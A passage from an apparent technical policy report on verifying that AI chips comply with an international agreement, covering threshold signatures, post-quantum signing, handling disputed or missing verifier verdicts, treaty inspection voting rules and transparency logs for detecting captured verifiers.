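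A dishonest coordinator cannot forge a signature, because it holds no secrets, but it can prevent one from being made. Any verifier can do the same by sending a faulty share or not responding. The coordinator can identify a faulty share by checking it against that verifier's public key, and then start again with another verifier. Connolly and colleagues mention an add-on called ROAST that lets signing succeed despite such disruption.

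All participants must sign exactly the same message, so the verifiers cannot each choose an expiry, and the members need a common rule, such as midnight on the following day. A joint refusal requires a separate signing run with its own quorum. If only two verifiers refuse, no threshold signature records their refusal.

### Creating the key without a dealer

RFC 9591 includes a procedure for creating the key shares in which a trusted dealer picks the key, hands out the shares and then deletes the key. That would hardly satisfy rival states, since a dealer who kept a copy could sign acceptances alone for years.

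Connolly and colleagues name distributed key generation as the alternative but leave the details to other documents. In its usual form, every verifier acts as a dealer for one part of the key:

1. Each verifier secretly chooses its own formula of the same type as f, with random coefficients.
2. It sends each verifier, privately, the value of the formula at that verifier's number. It also publishes commitments to the coefficients, so that recipients can check the values they receive.
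3. Each verifier adds up the five values it now holds, including the one from its own formula. The total is its key share.

The five formulas add up to a sixth, whose value at zero is the private key. Nobody knows this formula, and three verifiers would have to pool their shares to find it. Anyone can compute the public key from the published commitments. If a verifier sends values that fail the check, the others can exclude its formula before they finish.

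### Choosing between a list and a threshold signature

The table compares the two methods under a 3-of-5 rule. It assumes Ed25519, a widely used type of signature that FROST can also produce.

| | List of signatures | FROST signature |
|---|---|---|
| Size of three acceptances | 192 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Public keys to store | Five (160 bytes) | One (32 bytes) |
| Shows who signed | Yes | No |
| Replacing a verifier | Everyone who checks results needs the new key | Verifiers need new shares, but the public key can stay |
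| Rules with blocs or several thresholds | Any rule the checking program can express | Separate keys or specially designed shares |

The difference in size hardly matters to the secretariat. All 500,000 daily signatures would take up 32 megabytes, less than many phone videos.

Accountability matters much more, because if inspectors discover that an accepted chip was running forbidden firmware, the members will want to know who accepted it. A list identifies the three verifiers that did. An ordinary threshold signature looks the same whichever verifiers made it, so A, C and D could each claim that other verifiers had signed instead.

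The coordinator could keep a record by requiring verifiers to sign the messages they send during the two rounds, but then it would be storing separate signatures after all. Three captured verifiers could also bypass the record, since FROST works without a coordinator if the participants exchange messages directly.

With a threshold signature, the verifiers can change membership without changing the public key that chips around the world use. If F replaces D, they can create fresh shares of the same private key. However, the old shares still work with one another, so if A and C secretly keep theirs, they can sign with D's old share long after D has left. With a list, D's signature becomes worthless to anyone who has removed D's key. A later section covers replacing shares after a capture.

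Lists also work better for the more elaborate rules that rivals might negotiate. A program can easily check that the acceptances come from the required blocs, or apply a higher threshold to findings of violation than to approvals. Plain FROST fixes the threshold when the verifiers create the shares, so each threshold needs its own key.

### When the chip checks the result itself

A chip might have to check a joint result itself, for example if it needs a licence to keep running. Petrie and Aarne note that operators can deliver such licences by any channel, so the chip needs no internet connection. This suits data centres that keep their machines offline for security.

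With a threshold signature, the chip stores one key and makes one check. A processor that can already check Ed25519 signatures needs no new code for the signature itself. Still, Algorithm 1 is only a few lines long, and five public keys take up little memory.

An offline chip has two problems that neither method solves. First, it needs a reliable clock to know when a licence has expired. Petrie and Aarne suggest a secure clock or a counter of operating cycles, but an operator could leave a chip idle to save up cycles. Second, the chip learns about a new list of signers only if its operator delivers the update, and an operator who preferred the old signers could withhold it.

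To counter withheld updates, Petrie and Aarne propose stating in each licence the oldest firmware version the chip may run. The members could also state the oldest version of the signer list it may use. An operator could then ignore a change only until the current licence expired, which would take up to a day in the example but up to three months if the chips received licences quarterly.

### Short signatures that identify the signers

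Some schemes produce a compact signature that still shows who signed. With BLS signatures, each verifier keeps its own key, and anyone can merge several signatures into one. The joint result needs only that signature and five extra bits showing which verifiers signed. *Composable Attestation* (Sun and Evans, 2026) suggests BLS for merging proofs about the components of an AI system, and the same mathematics would work for verdicts from several verifiers.

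Dan Boneh and FROST co-designer Chelsea Komlo proposed a different compromise in 2022. The party that combines the signature shares encrypts the signers' identities and attaches a proof that enough authorised parties signed. The public can check the proof without learning who signed, while a designated tracer holds a key that reveals the signers.

Hiding which verifiers accepted could protect smaller members. If C's name were missing from the acceptances of A's chips, A might retaliate against C with tariffs. Under Boneh and Komlo's scheme, A would see only that enough verifiers had accepted. The members could split the tracing key among themselves, so that several would have to agree before anyone learned the names. But this wouldn't protect C if the members also kept a log of named verdicts that A could read, such as the one that stops operators from hiding refusals. The members would have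 to choose between open records and shielding C and D from pressure.

### A signature does not prove an appraisal

A valid signature shows that someone used a verifier's key or key share, but not that the verifier examined the evidence. For example, D's overworked staff might set their server to sign whenever two other verifiers have accepted. A joint result from A, C and D would then pass every cryptographic check even though only A and C had examined the evidence.

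FROST makes it tempting for a verifier to sign without appraising the evidence, because the coordinator sends out a finished message with the outcome already filled in. Connolly and colleagues advise signers to check what they are signing to avoid becoming "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". In their digital currency example, signers check that the relevant parties want the transaction. A verifier would likewise have to appraise the evidence and then confirm that the message matches its own conclusion.

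The members could make copying harder by using commit and reveal for the verdicts as well as for the nonce. D would then have to commit to its verdict before seeing those of A and C. It could still accept every attestation without checking it, and catching that requires the tests described in a later section.

### Preparing for quantum computers

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out the private keys behind Ed25519, BLS and FROST from the public keys, which would let an attacker forge verdicts. No such machine exists yet, but the risk matters now even if verdicts expire in a day, because chips installed today may store the verifiers' public keys for years and members may need old verdicts as evidence in a dispute.

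The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised signatures that should resist quantum computers, including ML-DSA. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, report that NIST plans to disallow its older, vulnerable signatures by 2035. It could still permit combinations of an old signature with a new one, which remain secure as long as either signature does.

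Verifiers that sign separately can switch to post-quantum signatures now by signing their verdicts with ML-DSA. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) gives signature sizes of 2,420, 3,309 and 4,627 bytes for the three versions of ML-DSA. With the middle version, the 500,000 daily signatures would total about 1.7 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick. If B distrusted an algorithm chosen by a US agency, it could use a national one, provided that everyone who checks the results supported it.

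Threshold signing is much less mature. *Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures* (De Sclavis, Nardelli and Pedicini, 2026) finds few quantum-resistant schemes, and these often have larger keys or signatures, or take longer to sign.

The difficulty comes from ML-DSA's reliance on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. ML-DSA signatures consist of small numbers. A signer who gets a number that is too large discards the attempt and starts again, because publishing it could leak information about the key. One signer can do this privately, but several have to run the check together on a secret that none of them knows. Shamir's method adds to the problem because multiplying a share by its coefficients, such as the 10 and −15 that C and D used in the example, turns small numbers into large ones.

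Designers can hide the key behind much more random noise instead of discarding attempts. Ordinary ML-DSA software cannot check the resulting signatures, which are also longer, at about 17 kilobytes according to *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026).

Another option is to split the key into pieces that signers only have to add. A 3-of-5 rule takes ten pieces, one for each possible group of three verifiers, and each verifier holds the six pieces belonging to its groups. Any three verifiers together hold all ten pieces, but any two are missing one. The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of verifiers, but is manageable for five. De Sclavis and colleagues add that this method makes it possible to check each signer's contribution and identify a signer who cheats. Hermine, the scheme they consider closest to FROST, splits the key in a related way and remains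 practical for up to 64 parties.

### Threshold signatures that ordinary software accepts

Chips that already support ML-DSA would need a threshold scheme whose signatures look exactly like ordinary ones. *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) compares several such schemes, including Quorus, which takes 16 to 29 rounds of messages per signature. Schemes with few rounds have so far worked only for a handful of parties, though that might be enough for five states.

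Kao and Chang's own scheme does more of its computation before the message is known. It then needs two rounds, or one if the members trust a sealed area inside a processor, which would make them depend on that processor's maker. For a threshold of k, the two-round version requires at least 2k − 1 parties, so five verifiers can use a threshold of three, but a threshold of four would require seven.

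Each signature in the scheme leaks a little information about the key, so Kao and Chang require a new key after about 16,000 signatures. At 100,000 joint results a day, the verifiers would have to replace the key every four hours and send the new public key to everyone who checks the results. The security argument behind this limit rests partly on a model rather than a proof. Kao and Chang also timed the scheme on a single machine, without network delays.

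Signing in batches would make the limit tolerable. A Merkle tree, which Sun and Evans also use, condenses a long list into one hash by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, repeating until one remains. The secretariat could group the accepted chips by a trio of verifiers that had all accepted them. There are only ten possible trios, so the verifiers would make at most ten signatures a day, and a key would last more than four years. Each chip would receive its trio's signature and up to 17 hashes, about half a kilobyte, which prove that it is on the list. However, results would arrive once a day instead of continuously.

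NIST has begun collecting such schemes but is not yet choosing a standard. Brandão and Peralta say the call gathers specifications and working code for public study, which may inform later recommendations. In the preview stage, teams present their plans before submitting full packages. NIST lists 60 previews, including FROST, Hermine and the threshold ML-DSA schemes TALUS, Quorus and Mithril. The teams behind TALUS and Mithril say patents or pending patents may cover their designs, so states would have to settle licensing before adopting either.

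In January, Brandao announced in *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (2026) that the full packages would be due in October. The last preview talks took place on 13 October, and as of 20 November NIST had not confirmed a deadline. States that need a quantum-resistant joint result before this work matures can use a list of ML-DSA signatures, which also shows who signed.

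## Handling conflicting and missing verdicts

Five verifiers that appraise 100,000 reports a day will sometimes disagree, and some of their verdicts will never arrive. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a chip with three acceptances and two refusals passes, although the two verifiers that refused it may be right. A chip with two acceptances and three refusals fails, but if a finding of violation requires four refusals, nobody can penalise its owner. The members need a way to find the cause of such a split and a rule for treating the chip until they find it.

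### Diagnosing a 3-to-2 split

Many splits will have innocent causes. Zhang and colleagues note that verifiers may hold different endorsements, reference values or policies, and that someone may also have compromised one of them. The secretariat should look for the innocent causes first. They are cheaper to check, and a premature accusation could turn a late software update into a diplomatic incident. The checks should run in this order:

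1. **Evidence and nonces.** The secretariat compares the evidence hashes and nonces in the five verdicts. If they differ, the verifiers judged different reports, and the secretariat sends all five the same one.
2. **Endorsements and revocation lists.** The verifiers compare the certificates they used and their lists of keys that the chipmaker has revoked. A verifier with yesterday's list may accept a chip whose key the chipmaker revoked this morning.
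3. **Reference values.** They compare their entries for the firmware in the report. One list may lack a new release or still include a withdrawn one.
4. **Policy versions.** They compare the text of the rules they applied. The policy hash in a verdict covers both this text and the list of approved firmware, so a mismatch does not show which of the two differs. Verifiers should therefore publish a separate hash for each.
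5. **Software faults.** Each verifier runs its program again on the same evidence, with identical lists and rules. If the programs still disagree, engineers look for the smallest piece of evidence that divides them, such as a certificate with an unusual date format, and compare the results with the specification.
6. **Bad faith.** The members should suspect it only if a verifier cannot reproduce the verdict it signed, or will not reveal which lists and rules it used. The next section covers how to investigate such a verifier.

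Each step depends on the ones before it. For example, comparing firmware hashes is pointless if one verifier has found that the chip's key is no longer valid.

The size of the majority proves little, because three programs can share a bug, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed, and a verifier that alone has an up-to-date revocation list will be in the minority. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a relying party report minority verdicts to a "Verifier Manager", a service that would then recommend those verifiers less often. Among rival states, this would penalise the best-informed verifier and give C and D another reason to vote with the majority.

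### Two verifiers without the new reference values

On Monday, the members approve release 12 of the chipmaker's firmware. A, B and E add its hash to their lists that evening, but the update does not reach C and D. Overnight, operators install release 12 on 20,000 chips. On Tuesday morning, A, B and E accept all 20,000, while C and D refuse them because the hash is not on their lists.

Chance can't explain the pattern. If C and D each wrongly refused 1% of compliant chips independently, they would both refuse only about two of the 20,000 chips. The secretariat finds that the evidence hashes and nonces match. C and D used the same certificates and revocation list as the others, and both accepted the same chips on Monday. But neither has an entry for release 12 in its reference values.

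C and D download the new list, check the members' signatures on it and appraise Tuesday's stored evidence again, so the chips do not have to sign anything new. Both verifiers now accept, which resolves the split. Their original refusals stay in the log because investigators may later want to know how often each verifier was out of date.

Allowing a verifier to correct itself undermines the rules that prevent contradictory results, because they assume that an honest verifier signs only one verdict on each report. If C signs a refusal and later an acceptance, an operator or a captured verifier could show the refusal to one member and the acceptance to another. Every verdict should therefore carry a round number, and the secretariat should count verdicts together only if they come from the same round. All five verifiers would sign again in round two, and the new result would replace the first.

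The chips kept their approval because three acceptances were enough. If E had missed the update too, all 20,000 would have failed on the same morning. The members can avoid this by asking operators not to install a release until all five verifiers confirm that they have its reference values. Operators could not wait for the slowest verifier before installing an urgent security fix, so confirmation from a quorum would have to be enough.

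Verifiers should also distinguish unknown firmware from forbidden firmware. C and D had not heard of release 12, but they had no evidence against it. They could have returned "unknown", which would not count towards a finding of violation. It could not count as an acceptance either, because firmware that an operator had secretly written would also be unknown.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about policy

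Verifiers can settle many factual disputes by running the appraisal again. They can establish whether a signature is valid, whether a hash was on the list, and whether the chipmaker had revoked a key by a certain time. To do so, they must store the evidence along with the certificates, lists and rules they used. They must also record the time of the original appraisal, since a certificate that was valid then may have expired before anyone repeats the check.

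The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a similar provision. It requires the secretariat of the treaty's organisation to store both raw and processed monitoring data and give every member equal access to them (CTBTO, 2023), so a government that doubts the official analysis can do its own.

Repeating an appraisal cannot expose a stolen key. It also cannot settle a dispute about a chip's location, because that depends on a landmark's timing measurement rather than on signed evidence. The verifiers can take a new measurement, but the chip may have moved by then.

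Rerunning the appraisal also fails to resolve a split when the verifiers agree on the facts but interpret the rules differently. Suppose C and D think the agreement forbids only debugging modes that let an operator alter the firmware, while B and E think it forbids every debugging mode. Each rerun will produce the same split. The secretariat can confirm the cause by asking E to run its program with C's policy. If the program then accepts the chip, C and E differ only about the rule.

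Only the members can settle that question. Baker and colleagues cite arms-control research that favours a permanent commission of experts to clear up ambiguities. Such a commission could recommend an interpretation, which the members would adopt as the next version of the policy. The test-ban treaty has a procedure for technical changes that might suit this purpose. According to the text on CTBTO's website, a recommendation by the executive council stands unless a member objects within 90 days. If a member does object, the matter goes to the full conference of members. A new interpretation of the debugging clause should apply only from the day it takes effect, because operators could not have known about it earlier.

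Some disputes combine factual and policy questions. Verifiers can test whether a firmware release has a particular security hole, but the members have to decide whether the hole is serious enough to withdraw the release. Separating the questions lets the verifiers answer the first while the members debate the second.

### The chip's status during a dispute

A dispute may last an hour if it is over a missing list, or months if it is over a clause. Until it ends, the members can accept the chip provisionally, refuse it or restrict its use. They can also send inspectors, but they would still need one of these three measures in the meantime.

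| Provisional outcome | Cost if the chip complies | Cost if it does not | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | None | Forbidden work continues | The operator |
| Refuse | The owner loses approval | Little | The owner's rivals |
| Restrict | The owner loses part of the chip's use | Some forbidden work may continue | Depends on the restriction |
| Inspect on site | Disruption and exposure of secrets | The operator may hide the violation before the visit | The operator, until inspectors arrive |

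If refusal meant that 1,000 chips had to stop for ten days, their owner would lose 240,000 hours of computing, worth about $480,000 at the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100. Provisional acceptance would avoid this loss, but it would allow the same amount of forbidden computing if the chips were being used to break the rules.

The outcome should depend on why the verifiers disagree. Provisional acceptance is reasonable when they disagree only about the meaning of a clause, since the operator may have followed one plausible interpretation. Refusal is safer when they disagree about whether a key is genuine, because the whole report may be worthless. Chips with a long record of acceptances could also get more leeway than chips that have never passed.

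Restrictions are attractive as a compromise but difficult to enforce. Aarne and Petrie describe baseline rules that a flexHEG chip could fall back on, which would allow little beyond small-scale computing. Chips already in data centres have no such mechanism, so an operator would have to promise to keep disputed chips out of large clusters. Verifying this would require inspectors or power meters.

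Aarne and Petrie also discuss a device that treats any disagreement as a refusal. Two rival blocs would each build a security processor for it, and the device would lock down if the processors' outputs differed. This would stop either bloc from exploiting a backdoor in its own processor, but an accidental fault in one processor would also lock the device. Applying the same rule to verdicts would have stopped all 20,000 chips running release 12.

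Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to inconclusive evidence, which the members could apply to a disputed chip as follows:

- The secretariat asks the operator for an explanation and a new report.
- The verifiers challenge chips at the same data centre more often, and inspectors interview more of its staff.
- The operator discloses more than usual, such as the full configuration instead of its hash.
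- In an emergency, the operator switches off some or all of the suspected machines until the investigation ends.
- The members impose part of a penalty, or impose the full penalty with some probability.

Partial penalties are meant to deter an operator from combining many doubtful cases into one serious violation. It might, for example, keep 200 chips in dispute at each of ten sites. Each case would look minor, but together 2,000 chips would be running under provisional acceptance. Baker and colleagues add that members could presume a violation if a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. An operator that refused to supply a new report could not then benefit from the lack of evidence.

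### Three treaty rules for contested inspections

When the operator's government objects to an inspection, the members need a rule for deciding whether it goes ahead. Three arms-control agreements handle this differently.

In 2015, Iran agreed with six other countries and the EU to limit its nuclear programme. The text, annexed to the UN Security Council's *UNSC Res 2231* (2016), sets out a procedure for handling suspicions about sites Iran has not declared. The IAEA first asks Iran for clarification, with no deadline, and may then request access in writing. Iran and the agency have 14 days from that request to agree on access or another way to resolve the concern. If they fail, a joint commission of the parties has seven days to advise on a solution, by consensus or with at least five of its eight votes. Iran then has three days to carry it out.

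The procedure therefore takes at most 24 days from the request for access, not counting the time spent on clarification. INSS, an Israeli research institute, points out that only the IAEA could start the procedure, so a government with its own suspicions would have to persuade the agency first. Carnegie Endowment (2015) notes that the wording is weak, since the commission would only "advise" on the "necessary means". The text does not specify what happens if no proposal gets five votes.

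According to EEAS's *Annex IV*, the commission's rules as published by the EU's diplomatic service, Iran has a vote like every other member. Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* notes that Iran, China and Russia could not block a decision without support from a Western member. After the US left the agreement in 2018, only four Western votes remained, so the other three members could prevent the required five-vote majority by staying away. A scheme that requires a fixed number of votes needs a rule for what happens when a member leaves.

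The test-ban treaty lets any member request an inspection, but at least 30 of the executive council's 51 members must approve it within 96 hours. Otherwise, preparations for the inspection stop. Neither the member requesting the inspection nor the accused member may vote.

Once inspectors are at work, the default changes to letting them continue. They must submit a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection goes on unless a majority of the council votes within 72 hours to end it. If the inspectors recommend stopping, they stop unless two-thirds of the council objects. But they need a majority's approval to drill or to stay beyond 60 days.

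The Chemical Weapons Convention puts the burden on those who want to prevent an inspection. Under *Article IX*, any member can request a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. The executive council can stop it only if three-quarters of all 41 council members (31 votes) decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused take no part in the decision, and the council's deliberations may not delay the inspectors.

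| | Iran deal | Test-Ban Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 5 of 8 to advise on a solution | 30 of 51 to approve | 31 of 41 to stop |
| Time to decide | 7 days | 96 hours | 12 hours |
| If the vote fails | Not specified | No inspection | Inspection goes ahead |
| Does the accused vote? | Yes | No | No |
| An absent member helps | The accused | The accused | The accuser |

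None of these votes is known to have decided a real dispute, though the Iran commission's work is confidential and a vote may have gone unreported. The test-ban treaty can take effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, and by November 2023 only 35 had done so, so nobody could yet request an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, but no member is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. The texts therefore show what rules governments were willing to sign, but not how well those rules work in a real dispute.

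### How the default shifts power

In the five-member example, A wants inspectors to visit a data centre in B. If neither A nor B can vote, C, D and E decide.

Requiring three-fifths of the full membership, about the share that the test-ban treaty requires, would mean three votes, so C, D and E would all have to approve. B could prevent the visit by persuading D to stay away, which is easier than persuading D to defend B openly.

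The chemical weapons rule cannot work unchanged in a group this small. Stopping an inspection would take four votes, which is three-quarters of the five members, rounded up. Only three members can vote, so they could never stop one. If the rule counted only those three, B could stop an inspection only if C, D and E all opposed it, so A would need just one of them to withhold its vote.

If each of the three had an even chance of casting the required vote, independently of the others, the inspection would go ahead one time in eight under the approval rule and seven times in eight under the stopping rule. If a simple majority of C, D and E decided instead, the default would matter only if one of them abstained or stayed away.

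The stopping rule makes it easy for A to harass B. A could demand visits to every data centre in B, partly to learn how they were built, and C's dependence on A might be enough to prevent each request from being blocked. The treaties try to discourage this. The chemical weapons council can consider making a state pay for an inspection it requested abusively, and the test-ban council can suspend such a state's right to request inspections or sit on the council. A test-ban request must also be based on data from the monitoring network or a state's own technical information. Members of an AI agreement could similarly require A to cite refusals by two verifiers independent of each other.

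Even a fast vote would usually be too slow to catch forbidden firmware, because an operator can restore the approved version within minutes, whereas traces of uranium can remain in a building for years. The members should therefore reserve site visits for things an operator cannot easily undo, such as missing chips, broken seals or a chip whose key is not on the inspectors' register. For firmware, the verifiers should be able to send a new challenge immediately, without a vote. Baker and colleagues observe that detecting a violation a few hours sooner may not help much if political deliberations take days.

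### When a verdict does not arrive

A verdict may be missing because the evidence never reached the verifier, the verifier could not or would not judge it, or the verdict was lost on its way back. The secretariat cannot tell which of these happened from a blank entry in its records. If B says it received nothing and the operator says it sent the report, either could be lying.

A shared log would help show who is responsible. The operator would enter its encrypted report in the log, and each verifier would sign a receipt when it collects the report. If no report is in the log by the deadline, the operator is responsible. If the report is there and the other four verifiers have collected it, B or its connection is at fault.

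Deadlines should leave time for repairs before earlier results expire. For example, verdicts might be due at 06:00 each day, and each joint acceptance might last until midnight at the end of the following day. If too few verdicts arrived on Wednesday morning, Tuesday's acceptance would still be valid for another 18 hours. A joint refusal on Wednesday should cancel Tuesday's acceptance at once because the verifiers would have newer evidence, but missing verdicts should not cancel it because they provide no such evidence.

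The members must also decide how to count a missing verdict. Counting it as acceptance would be dangerous, since an attacker who cut off three verifiers for a few hours could get any chip accepted. Governments do sometimes treat silence as consent. Under the Iran deal's procedure for nuclear purchases, a proposal went forward if nobody on the working group objected within 30 working days. That rule is reasonable for a written proposal that officials have weeks to read.

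Counting only the verdicts that arrive would be almost as risky. If an attacker cut off D and E, and A controlled C, then A and C could outvote B and pass a bad chip. The rule should therefore require three acceptances no matter how many verifiers reply. An attacker who cut off three verifiers could then block new approvals but not obtain false ones.

A verifier that has received the evidence but cannot judge it should sign an abstention that states the reason, such as unknown firmware or a clause still in dispute. This would help engineers find the cause and distinguish a genuine difficulty in judging the evidence from a broken connection.

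Verifiers under pressure could also abstain to avoid giving a verdict. Suppose that C and D abstain whenever they have doubts about a chip in A. If a finding of violation takes four refusals, B and E cannot reach that number without them. Each abstention should therefore have a time limit. If C and D had not reached a verdict after, say, three days, inspectors could visit the data centre without a further vote. The names of those abstaining could stay confidential unless a member asked for them. The Iran commission had a comparable rule. If any party requested a recorded vote, all the parties learned how each had voted.

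### Extending approvals that are about to expire

A serious outage could outlast the validity of the earlier results. Aarne and Petrie consider a similar problem with flexHEG firmware, which every approving state must sign. Each update has a limited lifetime, perhaps one month at first and eventually three months. If the owner has not installed a newer update by the deadline, the device locks down or returns to the restrictive baseline rules. This prevents owners from avoiding new rules by keeping an old version indefinitely.

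It also lets one state demand concessions in return for its signature, because every device will lock down if the states cannot agree on the next update. The danger is greatest if that state has secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips, since it could then refuse to sign and stop everyone else's chips while its own kept running.

Aarne and Petrie propose requiring fewer signatures to extend the current version than to approve a new one. A majority might be enough, or even a single state. If one signature were enough, any state willing to sign could keep the devices running during a deadlock.

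However, easy extensions make cheating possible. Suppose all the states agree on stricter firmware after discovering a new risk. One of them could secretly sign an extension of the old version and keep using it in some of its data centres. The devices there would see a valid extension and have no way of knowing that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie discuss three remedies:

- Requiring more signatures for an extension makes secret deals harder, but it brings back the hostage problem. With three states and a majority rule, any two can refuse to extend and make demands of the third.
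- Chips could attest which version they are running, and block any return to an older one. An owner could still claim that some chips had got lost in transit and run them at a hidden site.
- Each state could keep its signing key in a secure processor that numbers every signature and refuses to sign conflicting approvals. How to build this is still an open research question.

They also mention the opposite view, that a universal veto might be desirable because AI development affects everyone and should need the consent of all major parties. That argument may justify stopping AI research when governments disagree about its risks, but it does not justify stopping 100,000 chips because a network cable has failed.

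### Why verdicts are harder to extend

The five verifiers could adopt a similar rule for verdicts. If an outage prevented three acceptances, two verifiers could extend the previous day's results by 24 hours with one signed statement. The two verifiers should not both depend on the same rival, which rules out pairing A with C or B with D.

When states extend their approval of a firmware update, they know exactly what they are extending because the code doesn't change. This isn't true of a verdict, which covers only the moment when the chip signed its report. Extending Tuesday's acceptance to Thursday would hide any firmware change in between.

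Without new reports, an extension would amount to trusting the operator, so operators should have to submit daily reports throughout the outage, with fresh nonces from the verifiers that still work. The log would store these reports, and the other verifiers would appraise them once they were working again. The reports would not stop an operator from breaking the rules, but they would leave evidence unless the operator restored approved firmware before each one.

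Secret extensions are less of a threat here because the secretariat would recognise only extensions that appeared in the shared log, whereas a flexHEG device checks an extension's validity itself. The threat would return if chips had to check joint results themselves while offline, because they could not access the latest log entries.

The hostage problem is also smaller, since one silent verifier cannot prevent three others from accepting a chip. But extensions, unlike the firmware design, would give A a reason to disrupt the verifiers' connections if it knew that its chips would fail a new appraisal, because the old approvals would stay in force. The members should therefore allow extensions only for missing verdicts, and never for a chip that a verifier has refused since the chip was last accepted. They should also limit consecutive extensions, perhaps to three. When the last extension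 ran out, the chips would become unverified rather than non-compliant, and inspectors would have to visit a random sample of them until the verifiers were working again.

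## Detecting and replacing a captured verifier

A 3-of-5 rule can withstand two captured verifiers. But if A already controls C's verifier, one mistake or bribe at another verifier is enough to pass a bad chip. The members therefore need to find a captured verifier and take away its vote before another one fails.

### What a captured verifier can do

The table assumes that one of the five verifiers is captured.

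| What the verifier does | Does a 3-of-5 rule contain the harm? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts bad chips | Yes, unless two others accept by mistake | Disagreement with the others |
| Refuses good chips | Yes, unless two others fail to accept | Disagreement, complaints from operators |
| Stays silent | Yes, unless two others fail to accept | Missing verdicts |
| Sends different verdicts to different parties | Not if the other four are evenly split | Two signed verdicts on one report |
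| Signs without checking | Yes, unless two others accept by mistake | Test reports with known faults |
| Leaks evidence | No | Decoys, occasionally |

A verifier that signs without checking is hard to notice in normal operation. If 1,000 of 101,000 chips break the rules, a verifier that accepts every chip is right 99% of the time, as often as the honest verifiers in the earlier calculations.

Leaks are more likely with more verifiers, because each one holds a full copy of the evidence. If each of five verifiers had an independent 5% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 23%. The members could give each verifier a different decoy, such as a report from a data centre that doesn't exist. If intruders went looking for that data centre, the members would know whose copy had leaked. A decoy works only if someone acts on it, so collecting less evidence is the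 better protection.

### How public logs expose false certificates

Web browsers have a similar problem. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certification authority, and a browser accepts certificates from every authority on its list. One captured authority can therefore vouch for an impostor of any site. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how intruders broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011 and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. The attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list the certificates that authorities issue.

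The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* specifies the procedure:

1. The authority submits a certificate to a log. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period.
2. The operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and regularly signs the hash at the top.
3. Independent monitors download the new entries and check that they produce the signed hash. If the operator had altered or deleted an old entry, the hashes would not match.
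4. Each monitor searches the entries for certificates that concern it, such as those for its own website, and raises the alarm if it finds one that nobody ordered.

Many browsers reject certificates that lack timestamps from at least two logs. If a log operator breaks its promise, the monitor usually holds signed proof. But logs do not detect false certificates, so the system depends on people who look for them.

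The log of verdicts described earlier could work the same way, but the period for adding entries would have to be short. According to the IETF document, a false certificate can be in use for up to twice that period before monitors can find it. With a 12-hour period, a verdict valid for one day could expire before anyone saw it.

Besides the log, monitors would also need the evidence behind each verdict. A website's owner knows which certificates it ordered, and a chip's operator would similarly recognise a false refusal and complain. But no operator would complain about a false acceptance, so rival states would have to look for those by checking the evidence themselves.

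### A log that nobody was watching

Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued 12 certificates for Cloudflare's internet address 1.1.1.1 without the company's permission. Fina entered them in public logs. Cloudflare runs its own log and a monitor that warns customers about false certificates, but it noticed none of the 12 until outsiders reported them in September 2025.

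Cloudflare gives three reasons. Its monitor failed to send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Cloudflare also filtered alerts so poorly that staff could not have kept up with them, and for that reason it had not switched on alerts for all its domains. Staff then misjudged the first two outside reports, and only a third, on a public mailing list, led to an investigation. Fina said it had made the certificates for internal tests. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse, but could not verify Fina's statement that it had destroyed the private keys.

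A log with 500,000 new verdicts a day would create much more noise. Monitors should raise alerts for a few telling patterns, such as two different verdicts from one verifier in the same round. Each member should name the staff who must respond to these alerts.

### Keeping the log's operator honest

A log's operator could show one version of the log to A and another to B. Monitors could discover this by comparing the signed hashes they received, but Certificate Transparency does not specify how. A more recent remedy is to appoint witnesses, outside parties that sign the log's latest hash after checking that the new version extends the one they saw before. The specification *tlog cosignature* lets users of a log require signatures from a quorum of witnesses. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that develops such logs, cautions that a witness's signature shows only that the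 witness has not been given a second version, which could still exist.

The five verifiers could act as witnesses. The members should then require four signatures, not three, because a 4-of-5 rule prevents contradictory results when one verifier is captured.

A verifier might also sign a verdict and never log it. A newer design for web certificates, the IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), addresses the equivalent problem by requiring logging before a certificate is issued. According to slides from transparency.dev, the authority adds an entry to its own log and signs the log's hash, and witnesses add their signatures. The certificate is then a proof that the entry is in the log, so an unlogged certificate cannot be valid. If verdicts took this form, C could not give an operator a secret acceptance that the secretariat would count.

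### The IETF's standard for other signed statements

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a proposed standard the IETF published in June 2026, extends this approach beyond web certificates to any signed statement about a product, such as a list of a program's components or an audit report. The issuer sends the statement to a transparency service, which checks the signature, applies its own admission rules, logs the statement and returns a receipt. Anyone who knows the service's public key can check the receipt offline.

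A verdict could be one of these statements. The standard requires the service to log its admission rules and keep enough information for auditors to repeat its checks. The service may store hashes instead of full statements, which would keep serial numbers and firmware versions out of the log, although the order of entries can still reveal some information. An issuer may also register one statement with several services, so A and B could each run a log and the secretariat could demand receipts from both.

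But a receipt proves only that the issuer made the statement, which may be false. Issuers can also withhold statements, so the standard advises relying parties to reject any statement that lacks a receipt from a service they trust. It leaves penalties for dishonest issuers to others.

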